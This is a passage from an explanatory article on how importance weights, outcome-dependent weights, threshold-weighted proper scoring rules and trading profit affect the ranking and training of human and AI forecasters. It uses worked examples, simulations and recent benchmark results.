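| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.004 | 0.0079 | 0.011 |

Multiplying the scores on the 5% events by 5.3 would give both halves of the set equal influence. The forecaster with perfect foresight about rare events would then average 0.040, and the one with some skill on coin tosses would average 0.064, which reverses their ranking.

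The log score gives rare events more weight than the Brier score does. Metaculus cites its interest in "consequential tail events" as one reason for using log scores. But *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2013) notes that both rules implicitly reward a forecaster relative to a uniform baseline, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question.

Questions with numerical answers have hidden weights too. A common score for them is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for every threshold the answer might exceed. If the answer follows a bell curve, even a perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is proportional to the curve's width. A question whose curve is 10 units wide therefore has ten times the influence of one whose curve is 1 unit wide. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) proposes scores that remove this dependence.

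Adjusting for difficulty doesn't remove the hidden weights. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an adjusted Brier score that, on questions from prediction markets, subtracts the score the market price would have earned. This makes comparisons fairer when forecasters answer different questions, but if they all answer the same ones, it changes every forecaster's score by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

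### Why weights fixed in advance are safe

Let wᵢ be the importance weight of question i, pᵢ the probability that the forecaster believes and fᵢ the probability it reports. The expected weighted total of Brier scores is

Σ wᵢ[(fᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

If every weight is positive and does not depend on the report or the outcome, each term is smallest when fᵢ = pᵢ, so honest reporting is best on every question. Dividing by the total weight to get an average does not change this, because the total is also fixed. The same argument holds for any proper scoring rule, since multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which report does best.

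Weights can therefore change which forecaster ranks first without giving anyone a reason to report a dishonest forecast. In the earlier example, the town ranked its two weather forecasters by their unweighted average scores, and the one who missed the flood came first. Any weight above about 4 on the flood question would have put the other forecaster ahead.

If a question's weight depends on the forecast, the proof that honesty gives the best expected score no longer holds. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, suggests that a future version might score only the markets where an agent clearly disagrees with the crowd. Bold forecasts reveal skill faster, but this rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose the market probability is 50%, an agent believes the true probability is 56%, and only forecasts at least 10 points from the market count. The agent's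 honest forecast would not count, but if it forecasts 60%, it can expect to beat the market's Brier score by 0.06² − 0.04² = 0.002.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

It is tempting to say that a missed disaster should count ten times as much as a false alarm. Suppose an organiser multiplies the Brier score by 10 if the event happens and by 1 if it does not. The expected score is then

10p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²,

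which is lowest at

f = 10p / (10p + 1 − p).

A forecaster who believes 10% does best to report about 53%, which has an expected weighted score of 0.47, compared with 0.82 for an honest 10%. A belief of 1% becomes a report of 9%, and a belief of 30% becomes 81%. The log score leads to the same reports. In each case the weight multiplies the odds by ten, so 1 to 9 becomes 10 to 9. Annulling a question gives it a weight of zero, so annulment that depends on the outcome distorts forecasts through the same formula.

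Public debate often works like an extreme version of this rule, with a weight of zero on everything except disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015 but left the official with a reduced sentence of two years. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, journalists attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it. If people look at forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

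They demonstrate it with simulated numbers that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance is predictable and the rest is noise. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" takes the perfect forecast and adds 2.5 to it every time. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
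|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. The effect depends on how predictable the events are. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variance predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme outcomes too. Wars, crashes and earthquakes are hard to predict, so the dilemma is likely to matter for them.

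The same problem can arise in ordinary business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone had predicted the demand. If the shop checks forecasts only for days when it sold out, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low.

Outcome-dependent weights can also arise from timing. In a 2024 post on how to compare bots with people, Metaculus imagines a ten-year tournament of 100 questions that ask whether something will happen before the deadline, each with a 20% chance. After one year, about two questions will have resolved, both Yes, because a question can resolve No only at the deadline. On those two, an optimist who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while a perfect forecaster who says 20% has 0.64. The perfect forecaster takes the lead only in the tenth year, when the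 remaining questions resolve No, with an expected score of 0.16 against 0.25. The remedy is to leave each question off the leaderboard until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is already known.

### Two ways to repair outcome weights

An organiser who wants outcomes to carry different weights can adjust forecasts as part of the scoring, so that forecasters have no reason to distort them. *Weighted scoring rules*, a guide to the scoringrules software library for scoring forecasts, describes a method for this by the statisticians Holzmann and Klar. When a forecaster reports an honest 10%, the scorer converts it to 53%, the report that would otherwise have had the best expected score, and then applies the weight of 10 or 1, depending on the outcome.

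The repaired score is proper, but it penalizes errors of the same size differently. If the true probability is 10%, reporting 1% worsens the expected score by 0.36, while reporting 19% worsens it by only 0.06, although both reports are off by 9 percentage points. Under the ordinary Brier score, either report would worsen the expected score by 0.008.

The method fails if a No outcome has zero weight. The conversion then turns every forecast above zero into 100%, so everyone gets a perfect score on a yes-or-no question. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, recommends this kind of weighting only if every outcome has some weight or the events of interest are not rare.

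Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, attach the weights to thresholds instead of outcomes. Suppose a town wants to know how high its river will rise. The scorer splits this into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the river will pass 3, 4 or 5 metres, and gives the 5-metre question a weight of 10. Every threshold is scored whatever the river does. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of passing 5 metres loses 0.1 if the river stays lower and 8.1 if it passes 5 metres. An alarmist who says 90% loses 8.1 when the river stays lower, which is far more common. Because the weights are fixed before anyone knows the river's height, the proof for fixed weights applies. In the simulation, the extremist falls back to last place under this method (last column of the table above).

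The choice between these methods affects current judgements of AI. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model was generally the best when judged only on records that occurred. It was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times when judged by a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. It had predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, while the AI model Aurora had predicted 62% fewer.

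Neither ranking is neutral. The threshold-weighted error penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, and it resembles the errors that developers train AI models to minimize. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. The models are hard to rank partly because each gave a single number instead of a probability. *Beyond the record* (2026) proposes checking whether a forecast gives a record-breaking event a meaningful probability, and its results challenge the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

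### The statistical price of unequal weights

Weights that keep forecasters honest still make the average noisier. If the scores on n independent questions all have variance σ², the variance of their weighted average is σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An equally weighted average of m questions has variance σ²/m, so the weighted average is as precise as one based on

(Σw)² / Σw²

questions. This is the effective number of questions. Suppose 5 of 100 questions are important and the other 95 have a weight of 1:

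| Weight on each important question | Their share of the total weight | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100 |
| 5 | 21% | 65 |
| 10 | 34% | 35 |
| 20 | 51% | 18 |
| 100 | 84% | 7 |

If the important questions have a weight of 20, the organiser learns about as much from 100 answers as from 18 equally weighted ones. Telling the forecaster who said 60% from the one who said 70%, for events with a 70% chance, took about 340 equally weighted questions. With this mix of weights, it would take nearly 1,900.

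The formula assumes that score differences are equally noisy on all questions, but they are often less noisy for rare events. When two forecasts differ by 10 points, the gap between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a coin toss and 0.04 on a 5% event. Weights that only undo the hidden weights of a plain average therefore reduce precision less than the formula implies.

Current benchmarks have little precision to spare. With about 350 predictions, *Foresight Arena* can reliably detect effects of about 0.02, but the gaps between leading language models are only 0.005 to 0.01. If its questions were weighted like the 100 questions above, the smallest detectable effect would rise to nearly 0.05.

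Emphasising extremes within a single numerical question can also make it harder to identify the better forecaster. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the unconditional forecaster's CRPS was 24% worse than the perfect forecaster's, but its threshold-weighted CRPS was only about 6% worse. Lerch and colleagues also tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts, and the unweighted log score did at least as well as scores focused on extremes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain this result. If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the data, which is nearly what the unweighted log score does.

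Real forecasts are seldom exactly right, so the theorem does not settle the matter. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* reports that tests have more power when they keep more information about the region of interest. Allen accepts that weighted scores may be less powerful overall, but argues that any difference they detect is easier to interpret.

### Correlated questions

Important questions often concern the same event, which lowers the effective number further. Suppose the five heavily weighted questions are all about one war, and a forecaster's leads or deficits on any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number then falls from 18 to about 6.

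Reducing the weight of near-duplicates instead raises the effective number of questions. A set might contain ten independent questions and ten copies of an eleventh. If all 20 count equally, the copies make up half of the score but contain one question's worth of information, so the effective number is only 3.6. If each copy has a weight of one-tenth, the effective number rises to 11, the true number of separate questions.

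Metaculus proposed weights of this kind for its tournaments of AI forecasters. One set of questions asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox, a viral disease. The virus would either spread to many of them or stay contained. Metaculus suggested a weight of 1/2 for a question asked a second time, 1/3 for a third time and so on. For each question in a group of N logically related ones, it suggested

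log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Metaculus gives three related questions a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions, while 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship count as about 6. Metaculus admits that the choice of weights is partly subjective. The formula's total for three questions would be right if their scores had a correlation of 0.5, but its total for 15 questions would require a correlation of about 0.2.

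These modest weights changed some bots' rankings considerably. On a provisional leaderboard from September 2024, one of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th, largely because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half forecasts. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus concluded that the rankings were still very noisy.

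Metaculus uses the sum of the weights as the number of questions when it calculates margins of error. In the example with ten copies, this correctly gives 11. An organiser should not do the same with importance weights. If five questions have a weight of 20 and 95 have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 195, which is almost twice the number of questions asked and more than ten times the effective number.

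Important questions can also be correlated with each other. A health agency might want the mpox questions to count for more because an outbreak would be serious, but for less because they overlap. It can do both by giving the whole outbreak a weight, say 20, and dividing it among the questions for the 15 countries.

### Should forecasters see the weights?

Organisers should fix the weights before the outcomes are known, but they could either publish them or keep them sealed until the forecasts are in. Publishing them changes how forecasters spend their time. If doubling the hours spent on a question halves the expected error, forecasters do best by dividing their time in proportion to the square root of the weights. A question with a weight of 20 then gets about 4.5 times as much time as one with a weight of 1, and the five important questions take up 19% of a forecaster's time instead of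 5%. AI developers could divide computing power in the same way.

Someone who wants useful forecasts should welcome this. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1971 that a scoring rule should make people "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know" (quoted in scoringrules). The extra effort is less welcome if the purpose is to measure general skill, because results on the heavily weighted questions will overstate how well the forecaster does with ordinary effort.

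Sealed weights avoid the shift in effort but can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose an organiser doubles a question's weight after hearing private news that makes a Yes more likely. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of such news, and that the chance of a Yes is 45% if there is news and 15% if there is none. The honest forecast is 30%, but the forecaster expects to score best by reporting (2 × 45% + 15%) / 3 = 35%. If the organiser had published the weight, the forecaster could have inferred the news from it and honestly reported 45% or 15%. Sealed weights therefore reward honesty only if they contain no information about the outcome that forecasters lack.

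### What happens when forecasters can skip questions

A forecaster who skips a question sets its weight to zero. Suppose a forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.10 on each of 95 ordinary questions and 0.20 on each of five important ones, which are harder. Skipping those five improves a plain average only from 0.105 to 0.100. If each important question has 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, skipping them improves the average from 0.151 to 0.100. The weighting makes the benefit of skipping the questions that matter most to the organiser about ten times as large.

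Requiring an answer to every question stops forecasters from raising their average by skipping hard ones, as does entering a default forecast for any blank. Another option is to add up scores relative to a benchmark instead of averaging them. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's rank in its tournaments depends on a weighted sum of peer scores, which compare each log score with those of the other forecasters on the same question. A skipped question adds zero. Forecasters then have no reason to skip a question just because it is hard, since the others find it hard too, but they still gain by skipping one on which they expect to do worse than the others.

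Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of this sum, to encourage people to answer every question. It describes the method as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Large importance weights undermine that condition by letting a few questions dominate the sum. The expected square of a sum is its squared mean plus its variance, so gambling on those few questions can raise a forecaster's expected prize even while lowering their expected score.

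### The case for equal weights

Whether weights are worth their price depends on whether forecasters who are good at ordinary questions are also good at important ones. Suppose the gap between forecasters A and B has a standard deviation of 0.09 on each of 100 independent questions. The chances that the better one finishes ahead are roughly:

| True difference in Brier score | Equal weights | Weight of 20 on the five important questions |
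|---|---|---|
| A is better by 0.01 on every question | 87% | 68% |
| A is better by 0.01 on ordinary questions, B by 0.03 on important ones | 19% | 69% |

In the second row, B is the better forecaster if the important questions matter 20 times as much as the ordinary ones. In that case, the wrong forecaster usually wins under equal weights, and adding more questions of the same kind would make this mistake more likely. But if skill carries over from ordinary questions to important ones, weighting only adds noise.

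Equal weights are also easier to explain and harder to dispute. The creators of *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, a test of how well AI systems understand office documents, collected importance weights from experts but kept unweighted scores as the headline result. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) explains that some experts rated almost everything as important while others reserved high weights for a few items. (Where better weights might come from is a separate problem.)

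Weights have helped in other kinds of grading. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tests a method in which a language model compares grading criteria in pairs to decide which matter more. The method beat uniform weights on all four benchmarks, and the exact ratio between the weights of important and unimportant criteria made little difference once it exceeded 2. The best weights for a forecasting contest are harder to check, because no answer key shows which forecaster should have won.

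Without such a check, weights chosen after the results are easy to abuse. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) describes replacing uniform weights with whichever combination best matched human judgements. This is a reasonable way to tune a measure against a known target, but a forecasting contest that searched for weights this way could favour almost any close competitor. After the town's flood, each weather forecaster could argue for a weight above or below 4, whichever suited them. Metaculus warns that once results are known, people can usually find a scoring method that supports the outcome they prefer, and it recommends committing to a method before collecting any data.

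Even with equal weights, the organiser influences the score by choosing which questions to ask. Fifteen questions about mpox and one about a possible war give mpox fifteen times the weight of the war. The organiser can therefore emphasise important subjects by asking more questions about them instead of giving a few questions more weight. If about half of the 100 questions concerned important subjects, those subjects would have the same influence as five questions with a weight of 20, and if the questions were independent, the effective number of questions would be 100 instead of 18. However, it is difficult to find 50 important questions that do not all depend on the same few events.

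## Can the scoring rule reflect the cost of acting on a wrong forecast?

An importance weight changes how much a whole question counts, but it does not distinguish errors that lead to a bad decision from errors that make no practical difference. Suppose a council will put up flood barriers if the forecast chance of a flood is above 5%. It will act the same way on forecasts of 40% and 70% but differently on 4% and 8%, and an ordinary Brier score does not reflect this.

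### The decision behind a forecast

Suppose a council can build a barrier that costs C and prevents a loss of L if a flood comes. Without the barrier, the council's expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of a flood, so the barrier is worth its cost if p is greater than C/L. This ratio is the decision threshold, c. If the barrier costs 1 and a flood costs 20, the threshold is 5%. This model assumes that barriers always work. The forecast also has to be about the water level rather than the damage, because a barrier could prevent the damage and make a good forecast look wrong.

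In a hypothetical example, four of 100 districts flood. Ana gives every district a 4% chance. Ben gives 8% to 40 districts, including the four that flood, and 1% to the other 60. Ana's Brier score is 0.0384 and Ben's is 0.0362, which is only 6% better. But a council that relies on Ana puts up no barriers and loses 80 to flood damage, while one that relies on Ben spends 40 on barriers and suffers no damage.

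A third forecaster, Cora, is certain about one of the floods and gives 3% to each of the other 99 districts. Her Brier score is 0.0291, much better than Ben's. If the council followed her advice, it would put up one barrier and suffer three floods, at a total cost of 61. For this council, the Brier score ranks the wrong forecaster first.

Cora would be the better adviser if barriers were more expensive. With the loss from a flood fixed at 20, the total costs are:

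| Cost of a barrier | Decision threshold | Relying on Ana | Relying on Ben | Relying on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| 1 | 5% | 80 | 40 | 61 |
| 2 | 10% | 80 | 80 | 62 |
| 10 | 50% | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Ben is the best adviser for thresholds from 1% to about 7.7%, and Cora is the best for all higher ones.

### From one threshold to the Brier score

Even a council with perfect foresight would have to pay for four barriers, so a fair score should count only the avoidable costs. An unnecessary barrier wastes C. A missed flood costs L but saves the price of a barrier, so the avoidable cost is L − C. Dividing both by L gives the loss at one threshold:

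c if the forecast is above c and the event does not happen

1 − c if the forecast is c or lower and the event happens

0 otherwise.

At a threshold of 5%, a missed flood counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. This loss does not encourage forecasters to exaggerate, unlike a Brier score whose weight depends on the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is p expects to lose c(1 − p) by forecasting above the threshold c, and (1 − c)p by forecasting below it. The first loss is smaller only when p is greater than c, so no forecast has a lower expected loss than an honest one. The loss is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of the threshold as p has the same expected loss.

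Averaging this loss evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 removes that weakness. If the event does not happen, a forecast f incurs a loss of c at every threshold below f, which gives

∫₀ᶠ c dc = f²/2.

If the event happens, the forecast incurs a loss of 1 − c at every threshold from f upwards, which gives

∫ᶠ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − f)²/2.

These are half the Brier scores for a No and a Yes. The Brier score therefore suits users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Cora has the best Brier score because she is the best adviser over more than 90% of that range, although few councils would wait for a 50% chance of a flood before acting.

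Schervish (1989) proved a much more general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showing that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the losses at single thresholds. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing a weight w(c) for each threshold c, and the score is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight.

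The log score weights each threshold c by 1/[c(1 − c)], which is 4 at 50% and about 21 at 5%, so rare events count for more. Cora's lead over Ben almost disappears under this score, with Cora at −0.134 and Ben at −0.137.

### Putting the weight where the decisions are

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proposed a family of scores whose weights can be moved along the scale. In the beta family, the weight is proportional to

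c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting both parameters, α and β, to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. When both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β). Increasing both in the same proportion concentrates the weight around that average.

Beta(1, 19) has an average threshold of 5% and would suit the flood council. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, Ana's average loss is 0.026, Ben's is 0.016 and Cora's is 0.021. Ben now ranks first, and none of the three has a reason to report a probability they don't believe.

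Putting all the weight on exactly 5% would let small accidents have a large effect on the result. If two of the four floods had happened outside Ben's 40 districts, he would have tied with Ana at a cost of 80. Concentrated weights also leave most differences between forecasts unscored. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, give the example of Beta(30, 90), which is centred on 25%. It is technically strictly proper, but it gives practically equal scores to someone who always says 50% and someone who always says 85%. They suggest treating α + β as a measure of how sure the scorer is about the threshold. A council with only a rough estimate of flood damage should spread the weight more widely.

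Merkle and Steyvers also tested how much the choice matters, using forecasts of world events that members of the public made on a website. For ten people who had answered the same 21 questions, the rankings under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15. One person fell from third place under the Brier score to tenth under the log score because of a few extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Ten people and 21 questions are too few to show how often rankings change this much.

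In a larger comparison of 624 people, the crowd's average forecast beat 519 of them under the Brier score, but only 333 under Beta(0.4, 3.45), which emphasises thresholds around 10%. Merkle and Steyvers explain that the average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but gave too low a probability to some of the changes that did happen. Someone who needs early warning of a coup could therefore reach a different conclusion about crowds from someone who reads the average Brier score. However, Beta(0.4, 3.45) gives nearly equal scores to all forecasts above about 70%, so part of the drop may come from its failure to distinguish between those forecasts.

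### Scoring every threshold separately

Often nobody knows the right threshold, or users have different ones. A national weather service, for example, cannot ask every farmer and airline about their costs. The scorer can then plot the average loss at each threshold instead of combining the losses into a single number. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Similar plots for weather forecasts date back to the 1950s.

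A Murphy diagram plots loss against threshold, with one curve for each forecaster. The area under a curve is half the forecaster's Brier score. One forecaster dominates another if the first forecaster's curve is never above the second's and is below it somewhere. The dominant forecaster then scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule. Ben dominates Ana, but Ben's and Cora's curves cross at about 7.7%, so their ranking depends on who is using the forecasts.

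Dominance may be uncommon among real forecasters. Ehm and colleagues drew a Murphy diagram for ten forecasters, using artificial data that imitated the real forecasts on the 21 questions. Only three of the 45 pairs had a clear winner at every threshold. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but not at all thresholds.

The result was more decisive for forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters, where a survey of professional forecasters had a lower loss at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates. The survey's lead was statistically clear only at low thresholds, partly because recessions are rare. A forecaster with a lower loss at every threshold in one sample may therefore not keep that lead in another.

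### Training one model on five scoring rules

Developers also use scoring rules as rewards when they train AI forecasters. Under every strictly proper rule, the ideal forecast is the true probability, but a model with limited training may get closer to it under some rules than others. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

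They generated 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The questions covered subjects such as politics, business and sport, and resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. The model saw only summaries of news published before that date. For each training question, it made eight attempts, each ending in a probability. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for that question's eight attempts more likely and those below it less likely.

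The researchers trained five copies that differed only in the rule used as the reward. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by √(f² + (1 − f)²), and two members of the beta family. Beta(2, 8) emphasises low thresholds, with an average of 20%, and Beta(8, 8) concentrates on thresholds near 50%. Each model answered every test question five times, and all the answers counted:

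| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 |

Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between the forecasts in a bin and the frequency of Yes, not the squared gap used in the Brier decomposition. Always forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of about 0.204.

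Training on any of the rules improved the Brier score significantly. The choice of rule mattered less, since the best four models were within 0.0032 of each other. Calibration varied more, and the model trained on Beta(8, 8) had more than twice the calibration error of the one trained on the log score. One likely reason is that less than half a per cent of Beta(8, 8)'s weight is on thresholds below 20%. When an event doesn't happen, a model therefore gets almost the same reward for forecasting 2% as 20%, and most of the answers in the training set were No.

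The results do not support training a model on a scoring rule matched to a user's decision threshold. When Turtel and colleagues scored every model under all five rules, the models trained on the spherical and beta rules did not come first on their own rules. The model trained on Beta(8, 8) came last of the five trained models on that rule. Buja and colleagues had expected tailored weights to help mainly simple models that cannot fit the whole range of probabilities well, and to matter less for flexible ones. A large language model is very flexible, and a rule that gives little weight to part of the range may provide less feedback.

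The models also differed in the kinds of errors they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about outcomes, and less random noise. They estimated that extra information improved the Brier score by 3.7% of the untrained model's score after training on the Brier rule, but by only 1.3% after training on the log rule. Noise reduction improved it by an estimated 2.6% after training on the log rule and 0.4% after training on the Brier rule. Noise matters to someone who acts on a single answer, but someone who can ask several times can reduce it by combining the answers. When they took the median of each model's five answers, the model trained on the Brier score came first under all five scoring rules.

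These rankings are uncertain because the main comparison used only one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for two of the rules. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for the log rule and 0.1662 for the Brier rule, the reverse of their order in the table. Scores for the Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the best four rules. The log rule kept its advantage in calibration on average, and the difference in information and noise persisted.

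The experiment covered one model, one set of questions and one set of training settings, which may have suited some rules better than others. The model trained on Beta(8, 8) also wrote about seven times as much reasoning per answer as the one trained on the spherical score, so the rules were not the only difference. Because the comparison used average scores, it does not show which model would be best for a council with a 5% threshold.

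Technical details of training can also change what a rule rewards. Turtel and colleagues treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% to avoid infinite penalties under the log score, so a model had no incentive to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand disaster from a one-in-a-million one. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training AI agents to search for evidence and forecast, notes that a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper.

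Ye and colleagues also examine a common training step that Turtel and colleagues deliberately left out, which divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. This step can bias forecasts because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose a model makes many attempts that are all close to an honest forecast of 10%. Their Brier scores vary about nine times as much after a Yes as after a No, so the division gives a Yes one-ninth of the weight it should have relative to a No. By the formula that Ye and colleagues derive, training then pulls the forecast towards about 1.2%. In their experiments, this step made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

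### Trading profit as a score

In a prediction market, the price of a contract gives a decision threshold for each question. A "Yes" contract that costs q dollars and pays $1 if the answer is Yes is worth buying if the probability of Yes is above q. The buyer gains 1 − q if the answer is Yes and loses q if it is No, the same amounts as in the loss at a single threshold q.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced, uses this as one of its measures. It stakes an imaginary $1 on each market, buying "Yes" if the model's forecast is above the price and "No" otherwise, and reports how much comes back per dollar. These are the results for five models from 2025 and for the market's own probabilities on 1,367 events:

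| Forecaster | Brier score | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | $0.899 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but still lost almost six cents per dollar. Grok 4 came second of the five models on the Brier score and fourth on returns. Some of these differences are probably luck, since the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4's return is plus or minus ten cents. Sports made up 76% of the events, so the returns are also weak evidence about most policy decisions.

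Unlike a Brier score, profit does not reward a model for copying the market price. To make money, a forecaster needs to know something that the price does not already reflect, which is rare in an efficient market. *Foresight Arena* estimates that a forecaster can improve on a well-calibrated price by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score.

But the market's threshold may be useless to the person who needs the forecast. If a flood contract costs 12 cents, forecasts of 2% and 10% lead to the same bet against the flood, even though the council would put up barriers only for the 10% forecast.

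Staking $1 on every market also gives some questions much more influence than others. A dollar buys 20 contracts at 5 cents but two at 50 cents. If the prices are accurate, the return on a "Yes" bet has a standard deviation of about $4.36 at 5 cents and $1 at 50 cents. One bet at 5 cents therefore adds as much variance to the total as 19 bets at 50 cents.

Changing the size of the bets causes other problems. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, by a team that includes some of Prophet Arena's creators and a researcher at Kalshi, analyses a strategy that buys 2(f − q) contracts, where a negative number means betting on No. If p is the true probability and the trades do not move the price, the expected profit is

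2(f − q)(p − q) = [(q − p)² − (f − p)²] + (f − q)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's expected improvement over the market's Brier score. The last term is a bonus for disagreeing with the market, which can make a bad forecast profitable. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 60% and the forecast is 90%. The forecast is further from the true probability than the price, so the bracketed part is −0.08. The bonus is 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08. An honest forecast of 60% would earn only 0.02. A benchmark that placed these bets at fixed prices and ranked forecasters by profit would therefore reward exaggeration.

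In a real market, large purchases push up the price, which reduces the profit from exaggerating. With one kind of automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula, this extra cost exactly cancels the bonus. Profit then equals the improvement in the score, so forecasters can again expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, so the extra cost depends on who is offering contracts at that moment. Two equally good forecasters could earn different amounts because one traded on a day when fewer people were trading.

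A good forecast can also lose money through a bad betting strategy. The same paper gives an example in which the forecast is slightly closer to the truth than the market price. Betting by the Kelly criterion, a formula for maximising long-run growth, would still lose an average of 28 cents per dollar, because it sizes bets as if the forecast were exactly right.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, show how much returns can depend on the betting strategy. They replayed trades based on one set of an AI agent's past Polymarket forecasts under different rules. Staking $10 on each of 58 trades lost 10.7%. Staking the same total in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%. Their own system, which rejected 16 of the trades and set the stakes differently, gained 15.9%. The forecasts were the same each time, and their Brier score of 0.329 was worse than that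 of always forecasting 50%. The gain may well be luck, because there were so few trades and some were valued at market prices, as their questions had not resolved. But the range of results shows that a return measures the whole trading system, not just the forecaster. Wang and colleagues also cite a live test in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16% and 31%.

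A forecaster can be useful even if it is less accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. The forecasts evidently contained information that the prices lacked. A ranking based on the system's own Brier score, or on bets placed directly on its forecasts, could easily fail to show this.

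## Can the importance of a question be measured?

To give important questions more weight, an organiser has to put a number on importance. That number could come from expert ratings, the number of people or amount of money affected, the amount that traders bet, or the question's value of information, which is how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about something else. Each source favours different questions, and someone with an interest in the ranking could manipulate any of them.

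### Ratings, sums affected and trading volume

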